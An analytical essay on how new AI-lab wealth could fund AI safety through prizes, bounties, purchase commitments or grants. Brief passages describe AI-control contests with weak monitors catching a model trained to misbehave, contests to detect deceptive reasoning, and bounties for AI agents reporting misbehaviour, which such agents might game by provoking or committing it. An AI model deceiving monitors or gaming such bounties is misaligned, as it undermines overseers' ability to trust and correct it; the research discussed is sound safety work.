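The founders' pledge is only one source of funding. UA.News' *Anthropic's IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* summarises TechCrunch's estimate of the money from the company and its employees. Ransohoff's *The third wave of American philanthropy* (2026) values the OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI. These estimates use different dates and share prices, so their sum is only a rough total.

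| Source | Estimated value | Who chooses the recipients |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic's founders** | $112 billion | The founders |
| **Anthropic Public Benefit Fund** | $80 billion | Anthropic |
| **Pledges by Anthropic employees** | $23 billion | The employees |
| **Anthropic's matching gifts** | $53 billion | The employees, since the company adds to their donations |
| **OpenAI Foundation** | $220 billion | The foundation |

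Little of the employees' money is available yet. They could sell 10 percent of their shares on the first day and can sell another 35 percent after the company's first quarterly results, according to Mint's *Anthropic's $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. After that, most have to schedule each sale in advance, many at least 60 days ahead. KSL reports that many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

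Donors may then take years to spend the money. Many will put shares into donor-advised funds, accounts that give an immediate tax deduction but set no deadline for passing the money to a charity. Ransohoff assumes that donors will want to spend about 10 percent of their charitable assets a year, or $37 billion out of $370 billion. In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, the political theorist Rob Reich objects that even wealthy people have typically given only 1 to 1.5 percent a year. At 1.5 percent, donors would spend less than $6 billion a year. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, replies that donor-advised funds pay out around 20 percent a year on average. Reich accepts that donors who expect AI to transform the world within a decade have good reason to hurry.

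Nobody knows how much will go to AI safety. The Public Benefit Fund's first commitment was $200 million to study how AI affects workers. But even 5 percent of Ransohoff's $37 billion would give AI safety $1.85 billion a year, nearly twice what the field's nonprofits spend now. At $1 million a grant, funders would have to choose about 1,850 more grants every year.

### Why pay by results?

One entry to Manifund's competition argued that the field cannot solve this problem by hiring alone. Grant-making needs more staff as the money grows, whereas a sponsor can make a prize ten times larger without hiring anyone. An open prize can also reach people the sponsor has never heard of.

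The essay relies heavily on famous prizes. It cites the Ansari XPRIZE's ten-to-one ratio of spending to prize money, but that ratio does not show how much of the spending the prize caused. It also says that some entrants in Google's Moon contest later landed spacecraft for NASA, but none had landed successfully by mid-November 2026. A better example is the $100 million XPRIZE for carbon dioxide removal, which attracted 1,300 teams. Participating companies raised $3.3 billion while it ran, and they could hope to sell carbon removal afterwards to buyers such as Frontier, a group of companies that has committed $1.8 billion to buying it. Most alignment research has no such customers.

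Delaney's *AI safety prizes* gives more specific reasons, including the difficulty of choosing the right researchers in advance and some researchers' worry that taking money from people at AI companies could hurt their reputation. Delaney suggests that such donors could endow a prize with clear criteria and leave the judging to independent experts. Independent judging would help with the choice of winner, but the donors would still have chosen the question. The Public Benefit Fund has a further difficulty because Anthropic wholly owns it, according to The News International's *Anthropic pledges 5% of shares to new public benefit fund*. METR's own funding rules would make it hard for METR to accept a prize from the fund or from Anthropic's employees.

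Manifund gave its awards for essays on funding to ideas other than payment by results. In *Twelve essays we liked on EA funding, SF fieldbuilding, and decision-relevant forecasting*, it gave first place to Evan Miyazono, who wanted "field strategists" to look for important problems that no startup, law or research project would solve alone. Sophie Kim and Ady Mehta, who shared second place, called for more grant-makers with more varied views. Another entrant, Camerlinck, proposed scouts who would find unknown researchers and judge them by their work. All three ideas depend on people who can recognise good work early.

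### Large prizes and small bounties

The competition entry that favoured prizes proposed one of at least $100 million for a target that was hard to reach and easy to understand, but did not specify the target. Rethink Priorities had also had trouble finding a suitable target in 2022, when it looked at a prize of up to $1 billion for alignment. It listed suggestions from the Future Fund, such as explaining everything that happens inside an image-recognition network called GoogLeNet. That goal is easy to state, but judges would have to decide when an explanation was complete, and fully explaining one old network might not help with a modern one.

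Rethink Priorities suggested that a prize sponsor wait for a question that nearly all alignment researchers accept, that appeals to outsiders and that a determined sceptic has tried to find flaws in. It roughly estimated that a large prize would attract about 175,000 hours of work in its middle case. At that level, a $100 million prize would pay about $570 an hour, compared with $100 an hour for a researcher who earns $200,000 a year for 2,000 hours of work.

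The comparison overstates the prize's cost, since the sponsor pays nothing if nobody wins. With an 18 percent chance of a winner, the expected cost would also be about $100 an hour, but there would be an 82 percent chance that the question remained unanswered. The estimate is also weak, because it starts from a guess about how long mathematicians have spent on one of the Clay Institute's problems, and the investigation behind it took about 16 hours.

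Entrants for a $100 million prize would probably need years of funding before they could win, and smaller rewards shorten that wait. The same competition entry proposed bounties of $50,000 to $500,000, offered continuously for results such as reproducing a paper's main claim, building a working benchmark or verifying a circuit (a part of a neural network that performs an identifiable calculation). A reproduction is the easiest of these to check. A benchmark can run correctly and still measure the wrong thing, so somebody would have to judge whether it is useful.

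Bounties would let a small team take one job after another, and the sponsor could change the list as the field changed. But they would not save as much labour as the proposal implies. To spend $100 million a year on bounties averaging $100,000, a sponsor would have to write and judge 1,000 of them, or about 20 a week. It would also have to stop several teams from doing the same reproduction when only one could be paid. Reserving each job for one team would prevent this but turn the bounty into a fixed-price contract.

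*Ideas for how to spend very large amounts of money* suggests offering AI systems bounties for reporting misbehaviour by themselves or by other AI agents, and says researchers have run a few small experiments. A sponsor could check many reports against records of what the agents did. But an agent seeking the reward might provoke another into misbehaving, or misbehave in order to confess, so the sponsor would need to reward useful reports without making misbehaviour profitable.

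### Promises to buy tools and hardware

An advance market commitment for AI safety would pay a supplier when somebody used its product. The competition entry proposed one for independent audits, tools for understanding what happens inside AI models, and secure computing. Donors would publish a specification and add to the price AI companies paid, up to a set amount of use. Sales would show demand for the product, and suppliers could continue after the subsidy ended if customers were still willing to pay.

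However, the largest AI companies can already afford such products. Anthropic and Accenture both expect to spend heavily on independent evaluation over the next five years. A subsidy would make more difference to universities, government testers and small developers. Subsidizing audits could also reward the wrong quality. If AI companies chose the auditor and donors paid part of the bill, an auditor could increase its subsidy by being easy to work with. Donors could avoid this by choosing the auditor themselves, but then they would again have to decide whom to fund.

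Purchase commitments are slow to set up in any field. CGD, a global development think tank, reported in August 2026 that only a handful had followed the vaccine commitment of 2009, because they are expensive, take time to design and need an institution to run them. The Market Shaping Accelerator, whose director wrote CGD's article, has designed $10 billion to $12 billion of rewards and purchase commitments for products ranging from water sensors to antiviral drugs, but none for AI safety. The article also proposes a permanent "AMC bank" to standardise contracts, arrange independent checks and hold the money, so that companies can trust they will be paid even if payment takes a decade.

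Delaney considers hardware the most promising area. If governments agreed to stop training more powerful AI models for a time, they would need a way to check that data centres were only running existing ones. The AI Futures Project, a research group, has argued for modifying data centres so that they can do nothing else. Delaney suggests either a prize for a working prototype that meets set standards of cost and quality, or a commitment to buy a certain number of devices.

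Engineers could specify much of that target in advance. They could measure the device's price and its effect on speed, and check that it allowed a model to run but blocked training. Proving that it would resist a government determined to defeat it would be harder, because a test covers only the attacks the testers think of. A sponsor could hold back part of the prize until paid attackers had spent some months trying to defeat the device. Teams would also need chips, laboratories and specialist engineers to enter, so the proposal would probably need milestone payments. The devices would have a lasting market only if governments or AI companies agreed to install them, and a purchase commitment would be safer than a prize if that agreement was uncertain.

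### Contests to catch an AI system that misbehaves

Alignment researchers cannot yet define success well enough for an automatic test, but they can define some narrower tasks. Delaney proposes a contest in AI control, the study of how to use an AI system safely even if it is working against its users. Entrants would use a weak model to supervise a stronger one that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. A winning supervisor would have to catch a minimum share of the harmful actions within a limit on computing power. The contest would also need a limit on false alarms, since a supervisor that flagged everything would catch every harmful action.

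Judges could check the result cheaply, and a small team could afford to enter if the organisers supplied the models. However, a supervisor that catches planted misbehaviour might not catch a real attempt at deception.

Schmidt Sciences' *Request for Proposals, AI Interpretability* (2026) offers $300,000 to $1 million for projects lasting one to three years. One group of teams tries to detect deceptive reasoning in language models, and another works against them. Schmidt Sciences does not tell the detecting teams beforehand what kind of deception to look for, so they cannot build a method that finds only one known trick. It pays the teams in advance, so the researchers have salaries whether they win or lose, and the contest still shows whose methods work.

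### Awards for solving alignment and for past work

The largest proposal is an award of perhaps billions of dollars for "solving alignment". Delaney raises it as one option, and would pay only if a varied panel of AI safety researchers agreed with great confidence that somebody had solved the problem. That condition protects the sponsor, but entrants could not tell what would satisfy the panel. Researchers disagree about what a solution would look like, and some might refuse to agree as long as a new model could behave differently from the last. Few teams outside the AI companies could finance years of work on those terms. The companies also have the best access to the models, but an award would add little to their reasons for trying.

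Delaney expects progress to come in many small steps and so doubts that one big prize at the end is the best approach. Annual prizes for the best papers would reward those steps. They could exclude researchers at the leading AI companies, on the ground that academics and nonprofit staff care more about the prize money. Chen's *Sixteen schemes for AI safety* (2026) lists an "AI Safety Nobel Prize" among possible projects. Such prizes need no target, but somebody has to fund the work before any prize is awarded.

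A reader of Delaney's essay proposed that, for each of ten years, ten juries decide who had done most that year to make things go well. One jury would meet each year for the following ten years. Each would award $10 million, so the hundred awards would cost $1 billion. Annual payments would rise to $100 million in the eleventh year and end in the twentieth.

The delay helps because a paper that impresses the first jury may look useless to the tenth, while an obscure idea may turn out to have been important. Researchers would find it harder to please ten juries with work that only looked impressive. But the juries would still struggle to reward someone who had prevented a disaster, since nobody would see the disaster. The reader admitted that the scheme depends almost entirely on choosing the jurors and getting them to explain what they would count as success.

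Someone who won all ten awards for the first year's work would receive $100 million over the following ten years. At the start of that period, the money would be worth about $61 million to a person who discounts future money at 10 percent a year, and about $31 million to a person who discounts it at 30 percent.

### Is it cheaper to pay later?

Delaney argues that if a funder's investments are growing very fast, a prize paid later is far better than a grant paid now, because researchers start work today while the funder's money keeps growing. Delaney thinks the prize could easily do more than twice as much good.

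Suppose the funder earns 30 percent a year and promises $1 million in three years. To have that sum ready, it needs to set aside

$1,000,000 / 1.3³ = $455,000

today. So it can offer a prize more than twice as large as the grant it could make now. But another reader pointed out that the researcher also has to wait. The promise is worth less to a researcher who could earn a high return elsewhere or who has to borrow at a high rate. The table assumes that the researcher is certain to be paid.

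| Researcher's discount rate | Value today of $1 million in three years | Compared with the funder's cost of $455,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $751,000 | 65% more |
| 30% | $455,000 | The same |
| 50% | $296,000 | 35% less |

The funder gains only if it discounts the future more heavily than the researcher does. A researcher with a 10 percent discount rate would value $606,000 in three years as highly as $455,000 now. The funder would have to set aside only $276,000 now to pay it, 39 percent less than the $455,000. If the researcher's rate is 50 percent, the funder should pay now.

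A professor with a secure salary might be happy to wait for a prize, but a new nonprofit that has to pay its staff in the meantime might not find a lender at a reasonable rate. An employee of an AI company may own the same fast-growing shares as the funder, so waiting would cost them both the same. Outside investors could pay a team's expenses in return for part of the prize, but they would want at least the return they could get from those shares. Researchers who think AI may soon make money much less important, or cause a catastrophe, will also put a low value on a payment several years away.

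Fast growth is not guaranteed either. Delaney says a prize fund must be very unlikely to go bankrupt. To be safe, the funder could move $1 million into government bonds, but it would stop earning 30 percent on it. If it kept the money in AI shares, the fund might be unable to pay after a crash, and entrants would take that risk into account. The largest gains from paying later therefore depend on researchers accepting a promise backed by a volatile investment.

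Delaney also favors waiting because more capable AI could help judge the results, which would spare scarce experts from assessing applications now. This is plausible for work that an AI system can test, but for research on whether AI systems are trustworthy, people would first need a reason to trust the AI judging it.

### What prizes could discourage

A prize for one approach can keep people working on it after better ones appear. Delaney points to sparse autoencoders, a method for finding concepts inside a neural network that was popular among researchers but has since become less so. A large prize for improving the method might still have been on offer after most of the reasons for using it had gone. A researcher with a flexible grant could have changed direction without losing any money.

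A large reward for visible results could also draw people away from work that is hard to demonstrate. A benchmark score is easier to reward than an explanation of why the benchmark misleads, although the explanation may do more for safety. Rethink Priorities warned that a badly chosen question could lead outsiders to make AI systems more capable or spread dangerous ideas.

The secrecy that prizes encourage would be especially harmful in a small field. Delaney recommends smaller prizes along the way for teams that publish their findings, and rewards for promising failures. These measures would reduce secrecy, but they would also require judges to tell a promising failure from an ordinary one, much as grant-makers already must when deciding whether to renew a grant.

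### Should results replace grants?

The best argument for replacing most grants with payment for results is that a few dozen people cannot carefully choose thousands of projects a year. If they try, they will tend to fund people they already know, and their mistakes will affect the whole field. A sponsor that pays afterwards can see what a team achieved, and anyone with a good idea can compete without having connections to funders. PulseAugur's *AI safety advocates propose prize money to spur innovation* describes an essay with a similar position, which proposes rewarding outcomes, such as making a company's models harder to steal, instead of funding work.

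A prize removes the need to assess every applicant, but experts still have to write a target and judge the entries, and they come from the same small group as the grant-makers. Researchers also need salaries while they work towards the prize. A donor with more money than its few grant-makers can allocate could instead make larger payments in advance. *Ideas for how to spend very large amounts of money* imagines hiring 50 exceptional researchers at $100 million a year each and 200 junior ones at $10 million each, for a total of $7 billion a year. Its author calls this extremely optimistic, but it shows how a donor could spend billions on a few hundred people without a prize.

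Replacing up-front funding with payment by results is harder to justify for alignment research, because nobody can state most of the targets and a team may work for years before it has results. It is more plausible for finding flaws and reproducing results, because that work can be checked quickly and entrants wait weeks instead of years to be paid.

Most supporters of these ideas do not propose replacing grants. The competition entry that proposed a $100 million prize would give results-based schemes a significant share of the new money and leave the rest to grant-makers. Delaney first suggests paying researchers afterwards instead of giving them grants, but recommends combining the two for those who cannot finance themselves. CGD likewise says innovation needs both kinds of funding.
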